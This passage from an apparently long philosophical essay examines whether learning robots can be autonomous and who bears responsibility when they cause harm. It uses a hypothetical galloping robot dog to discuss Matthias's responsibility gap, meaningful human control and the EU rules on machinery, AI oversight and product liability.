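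Pianca and Santucci also report three objections by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig: people sometimes reorient their whole lives, so a rational machine might too; the ability to review one's goals is a sign of intelligence; and an agent that understands the world better will also understand its goals differently. The third objection is the most useful because it describes how a goal could change. A robot that learned what dinner parties are for might conclude that "clear the table" was never meant to apply while guests were still drinking. At first it would only be reinterpreting its goal, but people's values also change through reinterpretation, and it is hard to say when a reinterpreted goal becomes a new one.

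In 2022 Pianca and Santucci thought such changes were out of reach, partly because artificial agents were limited to narrow domains and so could not form a general picture of the world. That obstacle is smaller now that many robot policies start from models trained on varied text and images. Their other reason was that programmers fix the agents' goals, which broader knowledge doesn't change.

### The manipulation argument

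Many sceptics argue that robots lack some capacity that moral agents need, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä see a weakness in this argument, because roboticists can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that robots have all the capacities moral agents are said to need, including emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They object instead to how the robots acquired these capacities.

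The argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now loves long days at the office, and when she reflects on her life, she fully approves of it. According to Mele, Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

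Mele explains the difference with a condition on values and preferences, which he calls pro-attitudes. An attitude is practically unsheddable if a person's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Only practically unsheddable attitudes can be compelled. A person does not hold an attitude authentically if it is compelled and she did not arrange the compulsion herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give him a permanent disgust for cigarettes has arranged his own compulsion, so this condition doesn't make his disgust inauthentic.

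Engineers don't override a robot's earlier values, since it had none. Mele covers this with a devil who creates an agent with some unsheddable attitudes already in place. The devil bypasses no capacity for self-control, because the agent had none when he made it, but Mele still considers these attitudes compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply the idea to learning robots. In numbered steps, their argument is:

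1. An agent is autonomous in acting on a value only if it holds that value authentically, which depends partly on how it acquired the value.
2. An agent does not hold a value authentically if the value is compelled and the agent did not arrange the compulsion.
3. A learning robot needs some built-in objective, such as a reward function, or it would have no motivation to act or even to learn.
4. This objective is compelled, because other agents programmed it and the robot cannot shed it.
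5. The objective guides what the robot learns, and its later actions are rooted in it.
6. Therefore the robot is not autonomous in those actions, however much of its behaviour it has learned.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that learning can make robots unpredictable even to their designers. If the premises of their argument are true, this unpredictability makes no difference to whether the robots are autonomous, because all the learning serves an objective that the robot could not refuse. They present the argument as support for a common intuition. A later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, goes further and holds that products of engineering cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

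Premise 3 needs a correction. A reward function guides training, but a frozen policy runs without it, and a policy trained on demonstrations may never have had one. A policy also does not always learn the goal its reward expresses. The CoinRun program, for instance, learned to go right, a goal nobody had programmed. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that the built-in goal is whatever the policy ends up pursuing. The program could not give up going right either, so the conclusion still holds, but premise 4 can no longer include the claim that other agents programmed the goal.

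Premise 4 also conflicts with what Hakli and Mäkelä grant at the start. They assume a robot that can reflect on its values and adopt those it thinks are best supported by reasons. A robot that can do this with all its values can give up its original objective, so one that cannot give it up lacks part of the capacity they granted. The argument is therefore more convincing for existing robots, which cannot review their objectives, than for the ideal robot it is supposed to cover.

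### Genes, upbringing and design from the start

A standard objection to this kind of argument, aimed at premise 2, is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, so it would deny people autonomy too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside causes in general don't undermine autonomy, but manipulation does, and engineering resembles manipulation. They also say that compulsion need not come from an agent, which makes their reply harder to defend. People have strong desires for sugar and salt that they did not choose and probably can't shed. If compulsion can come from any source, evolution has compelled these desires in all of us. Requiring an agent would avoid that conclusion, but then a robot whose goals came from evolution or a random draw would be free of compulsion.

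They could answer by relying on premise 5. A hunger striker can't get rid of her hunger, but she can act against it for a cause she took up as an adult and could still abandon. A robot that has learned everything by pursuing one reward has no separate motive for acting against it. This answer works, but it changes the argument, because it distinguishes the two agents by what they can do now, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä wanted to distinguish them by their histories.

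The other main reply concerns design itself. Gudmunsen argues in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories of responsibility. He compares robots with people in thought experiments who were designed before birth. In one of Mele's, Diana, who knows everything about a deterministic world, puts together a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, after rational deliberation, Ernie decides to do exactly what she had planned. *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, works out what different theories imply about such cases.

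Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson reject premise 1. For Frankfurt, a person is responsible for an action if he identifies with the motives behind it, whatever caused those motives. A designed agent can do this as well as anyone, but so can Beth after her brainwashing, and many philosophers find it hard to believe that she is acting freely. Even if Frankfurt is right, his account doesn't show that the table-clearing robot is responsible for its actions, because the robot has no attitude towards its motives and so can't identify with them.

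John Martin Fischer agrees that an agent's history can matter but denies that being designed from the start is the wrong kind of history. The brainwashers replaced Beth's values with someone else's, but Diana had no existing values to replace. Mele himself thinks that people who believe responsibility is possible in a deterministic world should see no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who take their account of history from Mele. His two cases are compatible, though, because the devil's creature has attitudes it can never shed, while Mele describes Ernie as ideally self-controlled. On this reading, designing an agent does not by itself deprive it of autonomy, but giving it goals it can never abandon may.

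Derk Pereboom disagrees with Fischer about timing. In one of his cases, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and as a result he later commits a murder. Pereboom thinks it can't matter whether they did this forty years or a few seconds before the crime. Someone who shares this intuition has a reason to treat Ernie like Beth, but the intuition doesn't give them a reason to treat Ernie differently from the rest of us unless Diana's involvement matters in itself.

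Gudmunsen argues in his thesis that an agent isn't autonomous in an action if another agent's action is its causal source, meaning roughly the cause that explains it most strongly and reliably. Designers' actions are usually the causal source of what their machines do, since a designer who wanted a different action would have built a different machine. Parents' actions usually aren't the source of what their children do, because deciding to have a child doesn't reliably lead to any particular thing the child does later. Genes also shape what people do, but this doesn't make another agent the source of their actions, since evolution is not an agent. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing designed system is autonomous, but that people might create autonomous machines by letting them evolve.

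Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would still be autonomous if a freak electrical field had changed her values exactly as the brainwashers did, because no agent would be the source of her new values. This is odd, since she would have no more control over the change than in the original story. As in the casino example, removing one controller doesn't put another in its place. Gudmunsen can reply that freedom from another agent's control is only one of several requirements, which is why a roulette wheel doesn't qualify. But Beth meets the others, so he still has to call her autonomous.

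Gudmunsen's 2025 argument succeeds against the claim that no engineered product could ever be autonomous. He doesn't need to settle which theory is right, because he argues that each one leaves some way to design a responsible agent. He also says that the theories constrain the design differently, and that some constraints are much harder to meet than others. His argument therefore doesn't show that a robot trained by reward already governs itself.

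### Robots that set their own practice goals

Intrinsic motivation is the hardest case for the view that learning leaves a robot's ends unchanged. An intrinsically motivated robot picks its own practice goals or seeks out surprises instead of doing an assigned task. Pianca and Santucci call research on intrinsic motivation a first, concrete example of artificial autonomy, because the only goal people supply is as general as "be curious".

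Suppose that the table-clearing robot has the house to itself and measures how much its success at each practice goal has improved. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Practice goal | Success in 100 earlier attempts | Success in the latest 100 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cups | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Slide a plate to the table's edge | 94% | 96% | 2 points |
| Fold a napkin | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

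If the robot chooses goals in proportion to improvement, it will stack cups about 93% of the time (25/27). Once it has mastered the cups, it stops improving and so stops choosing them. If it occasionally tries something at random, it may eventually fold a napkin by luck, improve, and spend the next week folding napkins. It chooses its goals and gives them up without being told to, and these are two of the three parts of strong autonomy.

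The robot never changes its rule of preferring goals at which it is improving. An engineer could replace this rule with a preference for goals at which the robot fails most often, and it would then work on napkins indefinitely. She therefore still has a great deal of indirect control, even though she can't say what the robot will be doing on a given day. The robot can stop working on cups because it is no longer improving at them, but it can't evaluate whether the rule is a good one.

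van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, separate these choices into levels. At the lowest level, a robot finds the best way to do an assigned task. Above this are robots that set themselves sub-goals, such as learning to stack plates in order to clear the table sooner. At the highest level are robots capable of open-ended learning, which discover goals and acquire skills throughout their working lives. Even these have what van Lier and colleagues call a meta-task, which is to learn as much as possible. They reserve the setting of final goals for human or full autonomy, which they say is not at issue for such robots. Santucci is also one of the authors of this paper, so its agreement with the 2022 paper that people still supply the most general goal is not independent confirmation.

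Practice goals are hard to classify as either means or ends. A sub-goal is a step towards something else, and the robot could skip it if it knew a quicker way. But stacking cups is part of the learning itself. Van Lier and colleagues make a related distinction between rules that fix the content of a robot's behaviour and heuristics general enough to fix only its form. They think a robot with such heuristics has autonomy in its decisions as well as in its movements. This is a real gain over the robot that earns points for dishes, whose engineers decided what it should achieve.

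A defender of the curious robot could also argue that its fixed rule, "learn as much as possible", is no more of a constraint than the human desire for a good life. Hardly anyone chose that desire or could give it up, and it is so general that people interpret it in almost any way. This is a fair challenge, and the fact that humans wrote the robot's rule doesn't adequately answer it. A better answer is that a good life includes many things that can conflict, such as friendship, honesty and rest, so a person can use one value to criticise another, which the robot can't do because it has only curiosity to judge by. For example, a person who loves learning may still decide that her studies are making her neglect her children.

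Engineers could add more drives, such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged, but they would then have to choose how much weight to give each one. If they let the robot learn these weights, they would have to choose what the learning should improve. People's values also start from things they didn't choose, so this regress alone doesn't distinguish robots from people. The open question is whether any learning process could give a robot values that it could use to reject the ones it started with.

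Pianca and Santucci suggest where such values might come from, though they are addressing a different problem, how to get autonomous robots to behave ethically. They argue that a robot in a social setting can become autonomous only through continual interaction with people, from whom it learns shared norms, and they reject the view that autonomy means independence. They note that most research on intrinsic motivation uses robots in places with no people around. If they are right, a robot that practises alone has less human influence on its learning than one that learns among people, but it also has less chance of becoming autonomous.

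This would require the robot to learn something from the family that could count against its own rule, but the family would not have to script its behaviour. Suppose the robot noticed that its cup-stacking was frightening the baby and practised less from then on. If an engineer had included a penalty for crying, this would be weak autonomy. If the robot had no such penalty and had come to treat the baby's fear as a reason to be less curious, it would have begun to assess one of its ends.

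## Who is responsible for what a weakly supervised robot does?

Existing robots can't understand criticism of their behaviour or reply to it, so most philosophers who write about robot accidents assume that only a person could be to blame for them. Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn while operating, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

### The galloping dog

In one of his examples, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. The robot adjusts its own walk to improve its overall performance. After some experimenting, it starts to gallop because this reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. While running around the flat, it collides with a small child and injures him.

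Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents, or nobody. His general argument points to nobody:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. The manufacturer did not have this control, because the dog learned to gallop after the sale and nobody at the company could predict it.
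3. The parents did not have it either, because they used the dog as the manual told them to and the manual did not mention galloping.
4. Nobody else had it, and the dog itself can't be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the child's injury.
6. Yet our sense of justice demands that somebody should be.

Steps 5 and 6 make up the responsibility gap. Step 3 relies on Matthias's view that a manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. If somebody burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual can't transfer control of a robot dog whose gait changes after the sale, because it can't describe how the dog will move.

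Step 6 is necessary because Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames no one and shares the cost, for example through taxes. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey article, accordingly defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people have under the leading theories and how much they should have according to our firm intuitions. Matthias doesn't explain why the injured child differs from the lost vehicle. Perhaps people look for a culprit because the dog, unlike a sandstorm, seemed to do something.

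The argument depends mostly on step 1. Nobody at the company foresaw the gallop, but this clears the company only if responsibility requires control over the particular outcome, in this case a galloping dog injuring this child. We don't normally require that much. A person who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street can't tell whom she will hit, but she is responsible if she hits someone. Matthias writes only that an agent must know the particular facts surrounding his action. The manufacturer's action was selling the dog to families, and it knew that the dog could change its gait and had no speed limit.

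If step 1 requires only control over a risk, step 2 no longer clears the company, because the company could have capped the dog's speed. A defender of Matthias can reply that everyone knows bricks fall, but the company may never have thought about speed. The dispute is then about whether the company should have thought about it, which is a familiar question about negligence.

### Paying without being to blame

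Marino and Tamburrini think that Matthias applies the control requirement too broadly. They accept that a lack of control may rule out moral blame, but point out that courts have long made people pay for harm they did not control. Their examples include parents, pet owners, factory owners whose workers cause damage, and producers of goods. For producers, they cite the old legal principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which says that whoever gets the benefits of an activity also bears its burdens. The robot dog's manufacturer profits from selling it, so a court could fairly make it pay for the child's treatment even if nobody there could have foreseen the gallop.

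Parents are a weaker example than producers, because Marino and Tamburrini describe them as liable when they fail to provide adequate education, care and surveillance. That is a failure of control, even if no clear causal chain connects it to the damage. Producers' liability is enough to refute one of Matthias's claims. He deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, and he warns that learning machines threaten the foundation of liability in law. They do not threaten it if courts can order compensation without finding anyone at fault.

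The child's parents may still want to know whether somebody did wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give practical reasons for not relying on compensation alone. A company that can easily afford to pay may not change its behaviour, and liability requires provable harm. A manufacturer whose robot dogs gallop past toddlers without hitting any would pay nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think public blame or political pressure sometimes works better.

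### Supervising the dog

In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars ran into a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses the two crashes to argue that philosophers worry too much about responsibility gaps, because most robots don't act on their own. They have what he calls supervised and deferential agency, meaning they pursue goals within certain rules while somebody with authority over them can stop them or take control.

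Nyholm compares robots with children. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting for herself, but a child who rakes leaves because her father told her to is working with him, even if she does all the raking. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises while a child holds the gun, the adult is responsible. He thinks a driver who supervises a car is responsible in the same way, as is a company that monitors its cars and updates them to suit its own preferences. He suggests asking a set of questions to find out who is responsible, and most of them also apply to the dog.

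| Question | The parents | The manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the dog? | They can, if they reach it in time | It can't, unless the dog is online |
| Whose preferences does its gait reflect? | Not theirs | The company's, since it wanted a long battery life |
| Who can observe the dog? | They can | It can't, unless the dog sends data |
| Who understands roughly how it works? | Probably not the parents | The company |

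If the dog had been galloping for a week, the parents had time to notice and should have switched it off when their son was on the floor. If it first galloped that morning, they had no such chance, even though they were officially its supervisors. Nyholm doesn't try to settle how to divide responsibility when several people are involved. He also admits that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a robot and could neither stop nor update it. The galloping dog is not such a case, because somebody can pick it up and turn it off, even if too late for this child.

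Nyholm adds that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. If you choose to use a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, and you know you can't predict or control it, you can be responsible for the harm it does.

### Training the dog

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that robots have supervised agency but denies that this makes them partners. He uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared action. On this account, two agents do something together only if each intends that they do it, each intends this to happen through both their intentions and compatible plans, and both know that these conditions hold. A passenger may intend to use a car to get home, while the car has the goal of reaching an address. The car does its job well even though neither intends that they drive home together. The dog presumably has no intentions about the family,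 so it is hard to see the gallop as something they did together.

Köhler concludes that people use robots as instruments, as they use police dogs or horses. The adult in the bank robbery uses the child the same way. This view keeps Nyholm's verdicts but explains them better in one respect, because the duties that come with instruments apply even when nobody is watching. Whoever trains and sells an attack dog must train it well enough for its job, make sure the user can control it, reduce the danger and warn about any that remains. The user must protect bystanders and avoid making the dog more dangerous. Köhler holds robot designers to stricter standards than dog trainers because they have more control over what they make.

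Köhler also replies to the objection that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. If its behaviour is impossible to predict, he argues, choosing it for a dangerous job is reckless, although choosing an unpredictable chess program is fine. If people just can't completely rule out harm from a generally reliable machine, the same is true of a well-trained attack dog. He sees no moral difference between exposing a bystander to a 5% risk of harm from a dog and to the same risk from a machine that works by chance.

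By these standards, the robot dog's manufacturer should have checked how fast the dog could learn to move before selling it to families. Suppose the manufacturer did check, and also capped the dog's speed, tested it around obstacles and warned the parents, but the child still tripped over it. Köhler would call this an accident for which nobody is responsible. He would also deny that there was a responsibility gap, since a gap exists only if somebody ought to be responsible.

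The comparison with animals has a weakness. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well what a badly trained one may do, but nobody has that kind of experience with a new model of robot. Its designers may have more control than a dog trainer and still know less about the risk.

### Can blame be due when nobody deserves it?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, if somebody failed to take proper care, that person is to blame, even if her mistake led to the harm only indirectly. Otherwise the harm is blameless, and no blame is missing. They hold that the idea of a gap is incoherent, because it requires blame to be appropriate when there is nobody it would be appropriate to blame.

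This works well against a gap in which nobody is responsible for anything, but less well against a gap in the amount of responsibility. Suppose that ten people at the company each made a small mistake. For example, one engineer forgot to ask about speed, another skipped a test on a hard floor, and a manager signed the report without reading it. Each deserves mild criticism, yet a child is badly hurt. The total blame may seem too small for the injury, and that view is coherent. One may reply that the intuition is wrong, and that blame should match the size of the faults, not the harm. This dispute is older than learning robots. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies already produce such cases, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

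Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine has too little control over its behaviour to keep the risk to others morally acceptable. The dog has a control gap if it can't slow down for a child, and would have had one even if it had never hit anyone. Their account is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to sell the dog than to parents who want to know whom to blame.

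Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to leaving this to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could reasonably expect even when well-informed outsiders disagree. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on professional opinion in medical negligence cases.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps. Their other three concern explanations and duties.

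| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| **Moral accountability** | Someone who can explain what happened and why | The engineers can't tell the parents why the dog galloped |
| **Public accountability** | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council can't say why it allowed the dogs in its nurseries |
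| **Active responsibility** | People who see their duty to prevent harm and can and want to fulfil it | The engineers think only about battery life |

A gap in active responsibility may remove a gap in culpability. If the engineers could easily have thought about children and didn't bother to, their lack of interest is a reason to blame them. Better explanations would not necessarily help assign blame. An engineer might work out from the dog's records why it galloped, but only months later, which would not show that anyone could have known beforehand. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a car company's manager for releasing a vehicle she knew nobody could sufficiently predict or explain. They are less sure about blaming the developers under her, who have less say in such decisions.

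### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that designers address all four gaps by aiming for "meaningful human control", a phrase that became popular in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

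Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. A child on the floor is a relevant fact, and his safety is a moral reason that both the parents and the company have, but the galloping dog tracks neither because its gait responds to its battery. The dog could pass without understanding reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that "the system" includes the people and rules around the machine, so it might be enough if the parents used the dog only behind a safety gate. A self-driving car with its own lane and readable signs might pass with nobody supervising it, but they doubt that a system that can reprogram itself would always pass.

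Looking for the reasons behind a machine's behaviour can also identify people whom a court overlooks. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's wish to test unfinished software on public roads and the Arizona authorities' wish to attract technology companies. They hold both Uber and the authorities partly to blame, at least at first sight.

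Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use meets two demands. She must know enough about what the system can and can't do, and she must be aware that others may rightly hold her responsible for it and be able to live up to that role. With the dog, the engineers know that its gait can change, but they may not consider children their concern. The parents care about their child but don't know about the gait. So no single person has both the knowledge and the concern. The company could correct this by telling the parents how the dog learns, or by giving one engineer the job of checking its safety around children and the power to delay its release.

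A person can satisfy this condition by knowing that the gait can change and that nothing limits the speed, without having to predict the gallop. People can therefore have meaningful control over a weakly supervised machine. The conditions are less helpful when the relevant people have conflicting reasons. A child may want a lively robot dog, his parents a slow one and the company a long battery life, and tracking doesn't by itself determine whose reason should prevail.

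### Answering for the choice of design

Most of these replies lead back to a decision someone made before the dog learned anything. The company could have given the dog a fixed gait, a learned gait with a speed limit, or a learned gait with no speed limit.

Matthias considers the objection that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine at all. He accepts this if the manufacturer doesn't properly advertise the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. This is a reasonable defence of his lung cancer program, which is intended for places without an experienced pathologist. It doesn't apply to the robot dog, whose manufacturer accepted the risk to save a toy's battery and could have used a fixed gait. The makers of two equally unpredictable machines can therefore bear different degrees of responsibility.

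The company could foresee injuries even if it could not predict which children would be hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that it sells 100,000 robot dogs without a speed limit, and that each year one in 20,000 injures a child. The company should then expect five injuries a year. The risk to any one family is tiny, but the chance of a year without injuries is below 1% (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%). If a speed limit would reduce the expected number to one, leaving it out leads to about four more injuries a year. These statistics may not show who is responsible for a particular collision, but they are highly relevant to whether the company should have sold the dog in this form.

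The company would not have these numbers before the sale. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000, it would need to observe about 60,000 dogs for a year without an injury. But it knew that the dog could change its gait, that the training rewarded a long battery life, that nothing penalised speed and that families with small children would buy it. An engineer could work out from this that the dog might learn to move dangerously fast, even if she never thought of galloping. It seems fair to require the company to foresee the kind of harm but not the exact movement. The company would have a much better excuse if the dog had learned something that no reasonable engineer would have listed as a danger.

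That excuse would also work only until the first parents reported a galloping dog. The company would then know about the danger, and if it did nothing, it would be to blame for the next injury even if the first was an accident.

Luck complicates this. Nyholm describes an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that it would be unfair to single out the owner whose automated car happens to hit someone, because all owners create the same risk. They would make all owners share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. By the same reasoning, two companies that sold equally fast robot dogs deserve equal blame for selling them, even if only one company's dog ever hurt a child. But only that company would have anyone to compensate.

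### How EU law treats learning and supervision

Three European Union laws deal with learning machines at different stages. The Machinery Regulation mainly concerns safety before the sale, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight during use, and the Product Liability Directive concerns compensation afterwards.

| Law | Applies from | Learning | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinery Regulation (2023/1230)** | 20 January 2027 | An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour if they perform safety functions | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe |
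| **AI Act (2024/1689), Article 14** | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context | People must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system |
| **Product Liability Directive (2024/2853)** | Products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 | Courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn after the sale | Makers stay liable for defects in software that they still control |

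Under the Machinery Regulation, the rules for a machine depend on what its learned parts do. If a warehouse robot has a learned system that stops the arm when someone comes near, and this system keeps changing, an outside body must assess it. If the robot learns only how to grasp parcels and has a hand-written emergency stop, this rule doesn't apply. Self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and space. Manufacturers must consider the dangers they can foresee, at the time of sale, from intended changes in a machine's behaviour.

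The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that its makers trained with machine learning and then froze. The regulation also excludes many household electrical appliances that come under other EU safety rules. A home robot that clears tables could therefore fall outside the regulation, even if it works just like a robot in a restaurant.

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, and learning alone doesn't make a system high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products, generally only those that need an outside safety assessment. Many toys don't need one, so Article 14 might not apply to the robot dog. The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for the products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters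 Into Force* (2026) reports that these dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires the systems it does cover to be designed to help overseers notice anomalies and avoid relying too much on the machine. It doesn't specify how much a person must understand to oversee a system effectively, or what to do when the system acts faster than she can. Under another article, makers don't need a new assessment for changes a system learns after the sale if they planned and documented those changes in the original assessment. This gives makers a reason to set limits on learning in advance, but it's unclear how precisely they must describe changes they can't predict.

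The Product Liability Directive comes closest to answering Matthias's argument. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property but not purely financial losses, so the executive in Matthias's example could not claim under it for the meeting he missed while waiting for a lift.

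Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't do so if the defect comes from software that is still within their control, and being able to send updates counts as control. Suppose the dog goes on sale in 2027. If it is online, its manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it learned to gallop later. If it never connects to anything, the manufacturer might argue that the defect arose after its control had ended. The parents could answer that the dog was already defective when it was sold, because nothing limited what it could learn. The preamble supports their argument, but it isn't binding in the way the articles are, so courts will have to decide.

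The parents may share some of the fault if they had watched the dog gallop for a week. The manufacturer would still owe the child full compensation, because another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce its liability to him. National law determines whether the manufacturer could then recover part of the money from the parents.

A manufacturer has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The directive does not specify how a court should describe the defect of a machine that learns. The manufacturer may be able to show that the defect was undiscoverable if the court describes it as the gallop, but not if the court describes it as the dog's ability to learn to run at dangerous speeds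 near children, which any competent engineer could have discovered before the sale.
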